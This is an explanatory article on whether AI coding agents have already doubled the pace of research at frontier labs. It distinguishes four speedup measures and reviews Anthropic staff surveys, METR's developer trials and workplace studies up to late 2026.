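# Does AI-assisted software engineering already double the pace of research at frontier AI labs?

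## What does a twofold research speedup mean?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since early 2025 they have handed a growing share of their programming to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with limited human direction. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the agent Claude Code came out in February 2025.

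Building AI models is largely software work, so agents that program well may speed up the development of their successors. Researchers disagree about whether agents have already doubled the pace of research. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the meaning of "speedup", which is used for at least four different quantities. Correct measurements of these quantities can differ several-fold for the same lab in the same week.

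### How a lab improves its models

A lab can make a better model by training it with more computing power ("compute"), or by finding algorithms and training data that get more ability out of each unit of compute. Researchers find better algorithms and data mostly by trial and error. Anthropic describes typical progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart.

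Suppose a researcher thinks a different mix of training data would make a model better at arithmetic. She has to write code that prepares the data and trains a small test model, wait for a share of the lab's chips, run the experiment, interpret the result and persuade her colleagues that the idea deserves a larger test. Someone reviews her code before it joins the shared codebase. If the idea keeps working as the tests get bigger, it may go into the training run for the next model.

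*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches how a lab uses its compute in a typical month. The big training run takes most of it. Teams share the remainder, and each manages about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. While one team writes code or analyzes its results, other teams' experiments use the chips. If the chips are never idle, a researcher who finishes her code early still has to wait for compute, so she cannot simply run more experiments. She can, however, choose better ones or test them first with less compute.

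Coding agents started out writing code and have since taken on other research tasks. Early chatbots produced snippets that people pasted into an editor. By 2026 agents at Anthropic were running experiments, debugging failing training jobs and doing the first review of proposed changes. They are weakest at choosing which goals to pursue, where Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected coding skill to come before this kind of judgment, because it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth doing. Speeding up one step also shifts the delay to another. Anthropic now produces so much more code that human review has become a bottleneck.

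### Four quantities with one name

*Task speedup* is the time a task would take without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. In one incident from Anthropic's account, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two to three days, so the task speedup was about tenfold in working hours. Task speedup describes only the task or set of tasks measured, and it varies with the tasks chosen.

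*Value uplift* is the factor by which AI raises the value of what a person produces in a fixed time, allowing for changes in which tasks they do. People shift towards tasks that AI has made quicker, including some that would not have been worth doing without it. Doing those tasks is called task substitution, and it makes the gain in speed larger than the gain in value. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years, but Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened otherwise. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls a task a "Cadillac task" when someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the hours saved would suggest.

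METR also worked out that value uplift lies between two task speedups. The lower bound is the speedup on the work a person used to do, which leaves out the gain from shifting towards what AI does well. The upper bound is the speedup on the work the person does now, which counts hours as saved that nobody would have spent without AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) states this result formally for someone who divides a fixed amount of time to get the most value from it. If a person misjudges how much AI helps, their value uplift can fall outside this range.

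*Labour uplift* is how many times faster a lab's entire staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, calls this "serial labor acceleration" and distinguishes it from hiring, because doubling the number of people is worth much less than doubling the speed of the same people. Labour uplift also differs from the share of work that AI does. An AI that does 90% of the work need not make the staff ten times as fast, if only because people must spend time learning enough to direct it.

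*Progress speedup* is the rate at which a lab's models improve, divided by the rate without AI help. Effective compute is a common measure of improvement. METR (2025) defines the difference in effective compute between two models as the factor by which a lab would have had to increase its compute to get from the weaker to the stronger using only the older algorithms. These factors multiply, so doubling the pace squares the growth over a given period. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective compute normally grows ninefold over a period, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold rather than eighteenfold.

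However, nobody can observe how fast research would go without AI help. In practice, analysts divide the current rate by an earlier one, so the result also includes the effects of everything else that has changed since, such as headcount and chips.

### One researcher's week

Vera is a hypothetical researcher who works 40 hours a week. Before she had a coding agent, she spent 20 hours on code and 20 on everything else, such as choosing experiments, reading results and attending meetings. The agent makes her four times as fast at code and no faster at the rest. She also spends two hours building an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken her 60 hours by hand. METR used the dashboard example in a survey of technical workers to show how gains in speed and value can differ.

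| | Old week | Week with the agent | Time the new output would take by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 h | 19 h | 76 h |
| Everything else | 20 h | 19 h | 19 h |
| Dashboard | none | 2 h | 60 h |
| Total | 40 h | 40 h | 155 h |

Vera's task speedup is 155 ÷ 40, or about 3.9, over everything she did this week. It is 30 on the dashboard alone, but only 1.6 on her old week's work, because the 20 hours of coding now take 5 and the other 20 hours of work take as long as before.

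Measuring value requires choosing how to combine code and other work. METR's example takes the square root of their product, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. In units of one hour's work by hand, Vera's old week scores √(20 × 20) = 20, and her new week scores √(76 × 19) = 38 before counting the dashboard. Suppose the dashboard adds 2 points, as much as two more hours of her ordinary work with the agent would have added. Her total is then 40, twice her old score, so the value uplift is 2. Without the agent, she could have earned those 2 points in four hours of ordinary work, so she would never have spent 60 hours on a dashboard.

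If Vera were the whole lab, its labour uplift would also be 2, because she would score √(40 × 40) = 40 if she worked at double speed without the agent. But suppose the lab's research depends equally on people like her and on colleagues who set directions, allocate chips and review the code her agent produces. Suppose also that AI gives these colleagues an uplift of only 1.2. Combining the two groups by the same square-root rule gives the lab a labour uplift of √(2 × 1.2), or about 1.55.

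The lab's supply of chips, however, has not changed. Redwood Research has a rule of thumb for converting labour uplift into progress, though it acknowledges that the constants are uncertain. Under this rule, a labour uplift of 1.55 speeds up progress by a factor of a little under 1.2. Even if everyone at the lab had Vera's uplift of 2, the factor would be only about 1.3. Vera can therefore correctly report that AI made her 30 times as fast at one job, nearly four times as fast over the week, or twice as productive, while her lab's models improve less than a fifth faster than they otherwise would.

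Real estimates can differ by this much too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. Staff may well overrate themselves, but the different definitions alone could explain much of the gap.

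### Why two?

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, helped make a single multiplier the usual way to describe how much AI speeds up research. In its main storyline, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, which accompanies the scenario, defines the "AI R&D progress multiplier" as the number of weeks of work without AI that would bring the same algorithmic progress as one week with it.

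They assigned a multiplier of 5 to the superhuman coder, 25 to an AI that matches the best human researcher but works much faster, and 2,000 to superintelligence. The first multiplier is only 5 because, although they supposed that coding itself would go about 100 times faster, staff would still have to wait for experiments and argue about what to try next. On this scale, a multiplier of 2 comes before AI has taken over the programming.

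The multiplier counts only algorithmic progress and holds compute fixed, so it differs slightly from the progress speedup. Redwood Research guesses that a third of progress comes from larger training runs. If that is right and AI does not speed up those runs, a multiplier of 2 gives a progress speedup of about 1.7.

The twofold figure has official status because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due to AI, as a warning sign that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. The choice of two is still a convention. METR's 2025 pilot study on forecasting AI acceleration instead used a tripling, meaning a year's progress every four months.

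People who ask whether AI has doubled the pace of research are usually asking about progress speedup. If a researcher says she gets twice as much done, that is relevant evidence, but a lab full of such researchers could still progress at well under twice its previous pace.

Forecasts of AI capabilities depend on how much research has sped up. A capability four years away at the old pace is two years away at a steady double pace, and closer still if AI's contribution keeps growing. A large speedup also suggests that AI systems are already more advanced. Responding to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research considered the implications if the labour uplift at Anthropic were really 4, which Redwood's rule converts into a progress speedup of 1.75. The median forecast for an "Automated Coder", roughly an AI able to take over the programming, would drop from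 four years away to about 1.3. Almost all of that revision came from inferring that such useful systems must be closer to the milestone than they had seemed, rather than from the faster pace itself. After METR published findings on Anthropic in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* placed them several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and noted that many people had shortened their forecasts.

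A twofold speedup would also leave less time for checking models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. If a safety team needs three months to examine a model, capabilities will advance as far in that time as they used to in six months. Outside evaluators and legislators face the same time pressure, and they may have less AI help than the labs do.

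### Coding help and other help, one lab and every lab

AI-assisted software engineering is only part of what AI does at a lab. Models also suggest experiments and interpret results, and some run whole projects. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much coding agents alone help researchers at Anthropic, deliberately assuming that AI helps with nothing else. In Vera's case, the assumption matters a little. If we leave out the dashboard and AI makes her other work 1.3 times as fast, her value uplift rises from 2 to about 2.3. So AI as a whole could double the pace of research even if coding agents alone do not.

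Coding assistance is not always easy to separate from other help with research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents proposed hypotheses, wrote and ran the tests, and shared their findings. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents programmed throughout, but their work went beyond coding assistance. Measurements of progress speedup cannot separate the two kinds of help, because a model's benchmark scores look the same whichever kind went into it.

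The answer also depends on how many labs the claim covers. METR's November 2026 study, which covers only Anthropic, could show a speedup of at least twofold at one lab, but the claim that every frontier lab has reached that level is false if even one falls short. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that Google DeepMind's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research as of October 2026. By then, AI was writing more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, close to the share Anthropic had reported in May.

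## How much faster do people at the labs say they work?

Since at least late 2024, lab staff have been estimating how much AI helps them. The typical answer was a factor of about 1.2 then and about 12 by October 2026. Outsiders often have little other direct evidence, especially about models that a lab has not released. But the answers are hard to compare because the respondents, the questions and the models all changed.

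### Reports from 2025

Between November 2024 and March 2025, *AI 2027* asked four researchers at frontier AI companies, and one who had left, how much AI assistance was multiplying algorithmic progress. Their answers were roughly 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. At least two of the five seemed to have confused faster work with faster progress, which also depends on compute. Partly for this reason, the scenario uses lower figures of 1.05 for December 2024, 1.13 for April 2025 and 1.30 for December 2025.

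Soon after the scenario came out, a critic on an online forum argued that the true figure was already nearer 2 than 1.13. The critic relied on second-hand accounts. A researcher with a background in physics claimed she was producing two to ten times as much as before, and said she would not have taken on many of her projects without AI. The head of an 80-person engineering company said the latest models beat his best developers on well-specified tasks. Someone at a leading lab thought AI help for research engineers explained why the length of tasks AI could complete had started doubling every four months instead of seven.

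Other participants were unconvinced. One pointed out that heads of software companies have a reason to sound enthusiastic about AI in front of anyone who might talk to their investors. The faster doubling also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and their arrival explained it at least as well. The critic agreed that this explanation was more likely and no longer expected a figure above 1.5, but still considered one plausible.

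In another forum discussion, a participant wrote that research engineers were already reporting speedups of more than 3x. A programmer who worked with AI most days found that very surprising and put the speedup at 1.5x, or perhaps 2x in a good week. Someone else thought their output of web interfaces might have tripled, but mainly because AI let them take on projects they lacked the skill for. The first participant then checked with a contact, who confirmed a 3x speedup for writing code and added that waiting for experiments had become the bottleneck.

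An engineer who reported a 3x speedup and a researcher who reported 1.2x could both have been right, because the engineer was estimating the speedup on coding tasks and the researcher was estimating the effect on a whole company's algorithmic progress. One participant guessed that tripling coding speed would speed up algorithmic progress by perhaps 30%.

### Anthropic's surveys, from 1.5 to 4

Anthropic studied its own staff in August 2025, when its Claude 4 models were current. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company surveyed 132 people and interviewed 53. Anthropic reported that, on average, they used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. The company described this as a two- to threefold increase, which refers to the productivity gain, not to total productivity. If the gain grew from 20% to 50%, total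 productivity rose only from 1.2 to 1.5 times what it would be without Claude. Staff could fully hand over at most a fifth of their tasks, mainly tedious ones.

The next estimates came from a narrower group, Anthropic staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily. Anthropic published them in November 2025 in the model's "system card", a document that labs release with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The median was 2 and the mean was above 3, which implies that a few people gave very high answers. For example, if seven people answered 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2, 2, 3 and 10, the median would be 2 and the mean 3.1. Without the 10, the mean would be 1.9.

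Even the median of heavy users can be well above the company average. If 20 of a lab's 100 researchers are heavy users who have doubled their output, and the other 80 have gained 30%, the average multiplier is 1.44. A median of 2 among heavy users is therefore compatible with the 1.5 that Anthropic found among its staff in August. Persuading everyone else to use the model as much might not raise the lab's average to 2, because some people are heavy users only because the model suits their work.

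Readers of the card disagreed about how much to trust the answers. One forum commenter said they would be surprised if the true gain were more than 50%, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Another replied that developers had probably become better judges since they began using agents regularly. A third thought Anthropic's staff were probably biased towards their own company's models.

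Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about Claude Opus 4.6. The survey had 16 respondents, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and METR (2026) objected to its sample size and framing, among other things.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled a larger group, 130 people from across its research teams. It reports that the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Respondents were supposed to count only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

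### What did "4x" mean?

Anthropic first published the fourfold figure in April 2026, in the system card for Mythos Preview. The card gave little detail about the survey. The company wrote that it took the result seriously and that the figure was consistent with its own experience of the model, but did not make clear whether it believed AI had made its staff four times as productive.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's response that month, considered what the number would mean as a labour uplift, with AI helping as much as if the staff did everything four times faster. He thought this very unlikely, and would have radically shortened his forecasts of when AI will automate research if he had believed it. His own rough guess was 1.55, and he expected well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail to put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

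He listed other things "4x" might mean. Staff might take four times as long to do their current tasks without AI, in which case the figure includes tasks they would never have done by hand. Or AI might have been as useful as quadrupling the number of employees, which is a much weaker claim.

Another estimate in the system card made the labour-uplift reading harder to accept. Anthropic estimated that higher staff productivity would double overall progress only if the uplift were about ten times what it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Greenblatt replied that if staff really worked 40 times as fast, progress would much more than double. Either Anthropic had an unpublished model of AI progress very different from the public ones, or the survey answers mostly reflected a general impression of how good Mythos Preview was. He asked the company to publish the question and say how long people had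 spent answering it.

Anthropic later supplied part of this information in *When AI builds itself*, which gives the sample size and describes the question. It also says the true uplift in March was probably "somewhat lower" than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the details of the definition, and because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even so, Anthropic considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

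The description settles one point. Because the question concerned projects that people would have worked on regardless, respondents should have left out extras that only AI makes worthwhile. "Output", however, is open to interpretation. Vera, the hypothetical researcher whose agent makes her four times as fast at code alone, would leave out her dashboard, but she could still defend at least three answers:

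- 1.6, if she asks how much faster she could get through her old week's work.
- 2.5, if she takes what she produces now, apart from the dashboard, and asks how much longer it would take by hand.
- 3.8, if she compares the amount of code she produces with the amount she used to produce.

The last of these is close to the median in Anthropic's poll, although the value of Vera's work has only doubled. Anthropic's researchers may not have been counting code, but her case shows that a researcher could honestly answer "about four" while AI did nothing for half of her job.

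Taken strictly, the fourfold claim means that a researcher can finish what used to be a 40-hour week of work in ten hours. If she used to spend 20 hours a week in meetings, reading results and choosing experiments, even an agent that wrote all her code instantly would leave her with 20 hours of work. She can work four times as fast only if AI also shortens those other tasks. To some extent it did, since agents were by then doing more than writing code. One Anthropic employee commented around May that models could implement, test and evaluate ideas about ten times as fast as before, but that people still came up with the ideas.

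The same people can give very different answers depending on how a question is worded. In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic asked about output, which respondents could interpret as either speed or value.

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's post raised a difficulty specific to estimating labour uplift. People working at four times their normal speed without AI would still write less code than people with agents, because writing it by hand would still take more effort, and they would spend more of their time on other work. Someone estimating labour uplift therefore has to compare a mix of work that includes a lot of code with one that includes more thought and discussion, which is hard to do well in a quick poll.

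### The twelvefold answers of October 2026

The twelvefold figure for Anthropic's most capable internal model comes from informal Slack polls of the company's staff. METR saw the results while studying the company between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express, the figure was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, so the earlier figure was about sixfold. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

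News reports differ on whether the figure of 12 is an average or a maximum, and an average would be a much stronger claim. The Indian Express gives it as an average for productivity, whereas Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says employees estimated they could work "up to" 12 times faster.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence under either description. According to Infobae, it gave two reasons: people had put little effort into their answers, and individual gains are not the same as acceleration of the whole company. The lack of effort is a reason to doubt that respondents were really 12 times as productive, while the second reason would apply even if every answer were exact.

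The strict reading is also much harder to believe for a 12-fold speedup than for a 4-fold one. A researcher who could do everything 12 times as fast would finish what used to be 40 hours of work, including meetings, in 3 hours and 20 minutes. More likely, many respondents were thinking of the tasks they now give to agents, or of everything the agents produce for them.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. An employee who valued an agent's hour as highly as her own would already estimate her productivity at about seven times what it would be without agents. But employees cannot make full use of this work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and Wilmers and colleagues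 conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

METR also had access to internal surveys broken down by team and interviewed about 15 key staff. In the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR describes the uplift staff reported as dramatic but "challenging to interpret". It found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. This is a modest claim, because such answers would fit a wide range of speedups. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot examine it.

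Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious than the people polled. Responding to METR's findings in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

All of these company surveys took place at Anthropic, so they cannot show how much faster people work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which have different models and organize research differently. OpenAI has said that it is making strong progress towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028, but that goal concerns a future system and is not evidence of how much today's models help the company's staff.

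### What does the rise in the answers show?

| Date | Model | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 to Mar 2025 | Various | 5 current or former lab researchers | Effect of AI on algorithmic progress | 1.2 (median) |
| Aug 2025 | Claude 4 models | 132 Anthropic staff | Own productivity | 1.5 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users at Anthropic | Own productivity | 2 (median), above 3 (mean) |
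| Mar 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 Anthropic research staff | Own output on projects they would have had anyway | About 4 (median) |
| A few months before Oct 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic staff | Own productivity | About 6 |
| Oct 2026 | Most capable internal model | Anthropic staff in informal polls | Own productivity | About 12 |

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the typical answer at Anthropic rose eightfold. Some of that rise may come from changes in who answered and which quantity they estimated. The typical answer doubled between Mythos 5 and its unreleased successor. Those two results are probably the easiest to compare, because they are only a few months apart and both concern people's own productivity.

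A constant bias would not affect that comparison. If staff always claim twice their real productivity, answers of 6 and 12 correspond to true values of 3 and 6, and productivity has still doubled. But the bias may grow over time. Staff have to compare their present work with work done without AI, and their experience of that is becoming less recent. One Anthropic employee said in the spring of 2026 that they had last written any code themselves about five months earlier. Task substitution, which can inflate the estimates, also grows as agents improve. Enthusiasm for a new model may inflate them further. One sceptic, commenting on the Mythos Preview figures, noted that AI company employees had a long history of feeling that their next model changed everything.

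Even so, the rise is hard to explain by bias alone. An employee who moves from one model to the next within a few months can compare them from recent memory, which is easier than imagining a week without AI. Anthropic's staff consistently reported more help from newer models, and over the same period they handed much more work to agents. AI's contribution therefore very likely grew substantially between 2025 and late 2026. An estimate from August 2025, whether high or low, is weak evidence about Anthropic at the end of 2026.

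If staff tend to overestimate, their answers are more useful as upper limits than as measurements. The average answer of 1.5 in August 2025 makes it unlikely that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress by then, since people's own productivity normally rises more than the lab's progress does. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, doubling the pace takes a labour uplift of a little over 5, so the fourfold answer of March 2026 would not imply a doubling even if it were the true labour uplift for the whole company. The October answers are more than twice the uplift required, so AI could have doubled the pace even if staff overrated themselves by a factor of 2. However, these answers don't establish a doubling, because the respondents were rating their own productivity and not the whole lab's.

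## What do experiments and surveys outside the labs show?

Anthropic's staff may overrate how much AI helps them. Timing people's work with and without AI is the way to measure any such error. METR has run the best-known experiments of this kind, with open-source developers rather than lab staff.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped, but their results were hard to apply to real work. Some used artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a basic web server, and those with AI finished in 56% less time, but language models' training data probably includes many such servers. Other experiments followed developers in their ordinary jobs and counted lines of code or pull requests, which are sets of changes a developer proposes to a codebase. Those counts can rise without productivity improving, because AI writes longer code or because developers split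 their work into smaller pieces.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided both problems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the draw, AI could not influence which tasks the study counted.

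On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded the time they spent on each task, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks that allowed AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for that.

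Few people had expected this result. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, had predicted 38%.

The screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

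- Developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew their code very well.
- The codebases were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable.
- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers had built up over the years.

Several of these causes are specific to the setting. The researchers noted that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The models are also long out of date, so the 19% figure applies to early 2025.

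### How badly can people misjudge their own speed?

The trial is still a useful check on self-reports. Participants believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast as without it. Their tasks actually took 19% longer, so they worked 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

An error of that size would reduce the fourfold answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll to about 2.7, and the twelvefold answer of October to about 8. It is large enough to make a slowdown look like a speedup, but it cannot fully explain answers as high as Anthropic's. However, there is no reason to expect the factor to stay at 1.5. It comes from 16 people using early tools, who estimated the time they spent on tasks they had already defined. Anthropic's staff had to imagine their whole working life without AI, which leaves more room for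 error.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, possibly because it made the work less tiring. Some participants said that it did, although Becker and colleagues could not tell whether this contributed to the slowdown.

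People can also underestimate their gains. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), participants in an earlier experiment on a simple, well-defined task estimated their gain at about 35%, less than the experimenters measured.

Across the research literature, though, self-reports tend to be more favourable than objective measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review from November, found that most reported effects of AI coding assistants on productivity were positive, but that neutral and negative results were much more common among objective measurements and statistically tested findings. The review also notes that developers may feel more productive without performing better. A developer who finishes at the same hour but with more energy has benefited, but this does not speed up her lab's research.

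### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. The last column of the table converts them into task speedups, where 2 means twice as fast.

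| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Working twice as fast would cut the time by 50%, which is outside both of the newer intervals. Taken at face value, the follow-up rules out a doubling of average speed on these tasks and does not establish that AI helped at all. But METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit, mainly because people had become reluctant to work without it.

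Participants had to work without AI on about half of their tasks, and a growing share of developers refused to take part. One of the original participants was torn about returning and explained, "I really like using AI!" Developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing than they would have in the first trial.

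Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join the study told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a single task like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1 hour 50 minutes with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 18.5 with AI, a speedup of about 2.1. If he withholds the long task, the other nine take 18 hours by hand and 16.5 with AI, and the speedup falls to about 1.1.

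Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the most tedious tasks, the ones they finish make work without AI look faster than it is.

Agents that run in the background also make it unclear how long a task took. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task that would take her an hour by hand. She works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, then spends 10 minutes checking the result. She would appear six times as fast with AI if she recorded only the 10 minutes, but no faster if she recorded the whole hour. Participants told METR that they struggled to report their time for this reason. METR judged this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks.

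METR concluded that developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. The people and tasks missing from the data seemed to be a minority, which limits the bias, but they include the heaviest users of AI, who are most like lab staff.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) tried to estimate how large the bias might be. TFD found a speedup of 6% across METR's whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and that they resembled the high end of those included. This raised the estimate to only about 20%. But the adjustment doesn't account for missing tasks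 with much larger speedups than METR observed, such as one that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. TFD offered the 20% figure only as a rough illustration.

### A later trial and two workplace studies

METR had published no newer trial of developers' productivity by early December 2026. A small randomized experiment by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, had results much more favourable to AI. It tested how quickly people could reproduce a published result by running the original researchers' code. Five of the authors made 50 attempts on 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. They used Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for half of the attempts and no generative AI for the other half.

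Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent needed no help once someone had started it. The people who started those attempts could presumably have done other work in the meantime, which would make the saving in human attention even larger.

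Getting someone else's code to run is part of AI research, so this experiment is in some ways closer to lab work than METR's. It also suited the agent, because the participants did not know the code, whereas METR's developers had spent years with theirs, and because Nadgir and colleagues chose only papers that needed less than 45 minutes of computing. The participants were also authors of the study, and they had no independent way to check whether the reproduced results were correct. The experiment is good evidence that an agent could double the speed of one useful kind of task by mid-2026, but it provides little evidence about how much an agent speeds up a researcher's whole week.

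Studies of entire workforces have found smaller effects. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026, after the company began offering them Claude Code and a similar agent, Copilot CLI. Engineers who took up the agents completed about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have without them, and the gain did not clearly fade over the four months. These engineers already had older AI tools, so the figure covers only the gain from adding agents.

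Nobody assigned the agents at random, so adopters may have differed from other engineers in ways the researchers could not observe. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, also warn that a completed pull request does not measure value. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found support for this warning in data from more than 700 software companies. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), the companies produced 30% more lines of code after agents arrived, but the rate at which they finished features did not change significantly.

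### A survey of 349 technical workers

Because experiments had become so difficult, METR also ran a survey, more carefully than the labs had run theirs. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast but let them produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

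The range for value comes from three questions: how long respondents would need without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI it would take to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could still produce without AI. Some of that spread is a sign of guesswork, because answers to the first and third questions should agree but differed noticeably. For example, a person who would need two months to match last month's work should also say that they could produce half the value in one month.

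Respondents estimated their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that participants in METR's first trial believed they were getting at the time, when AI was in fact slowing them down. So the figure may reflect consistent memories of people's impressions rather than accurate impressions.

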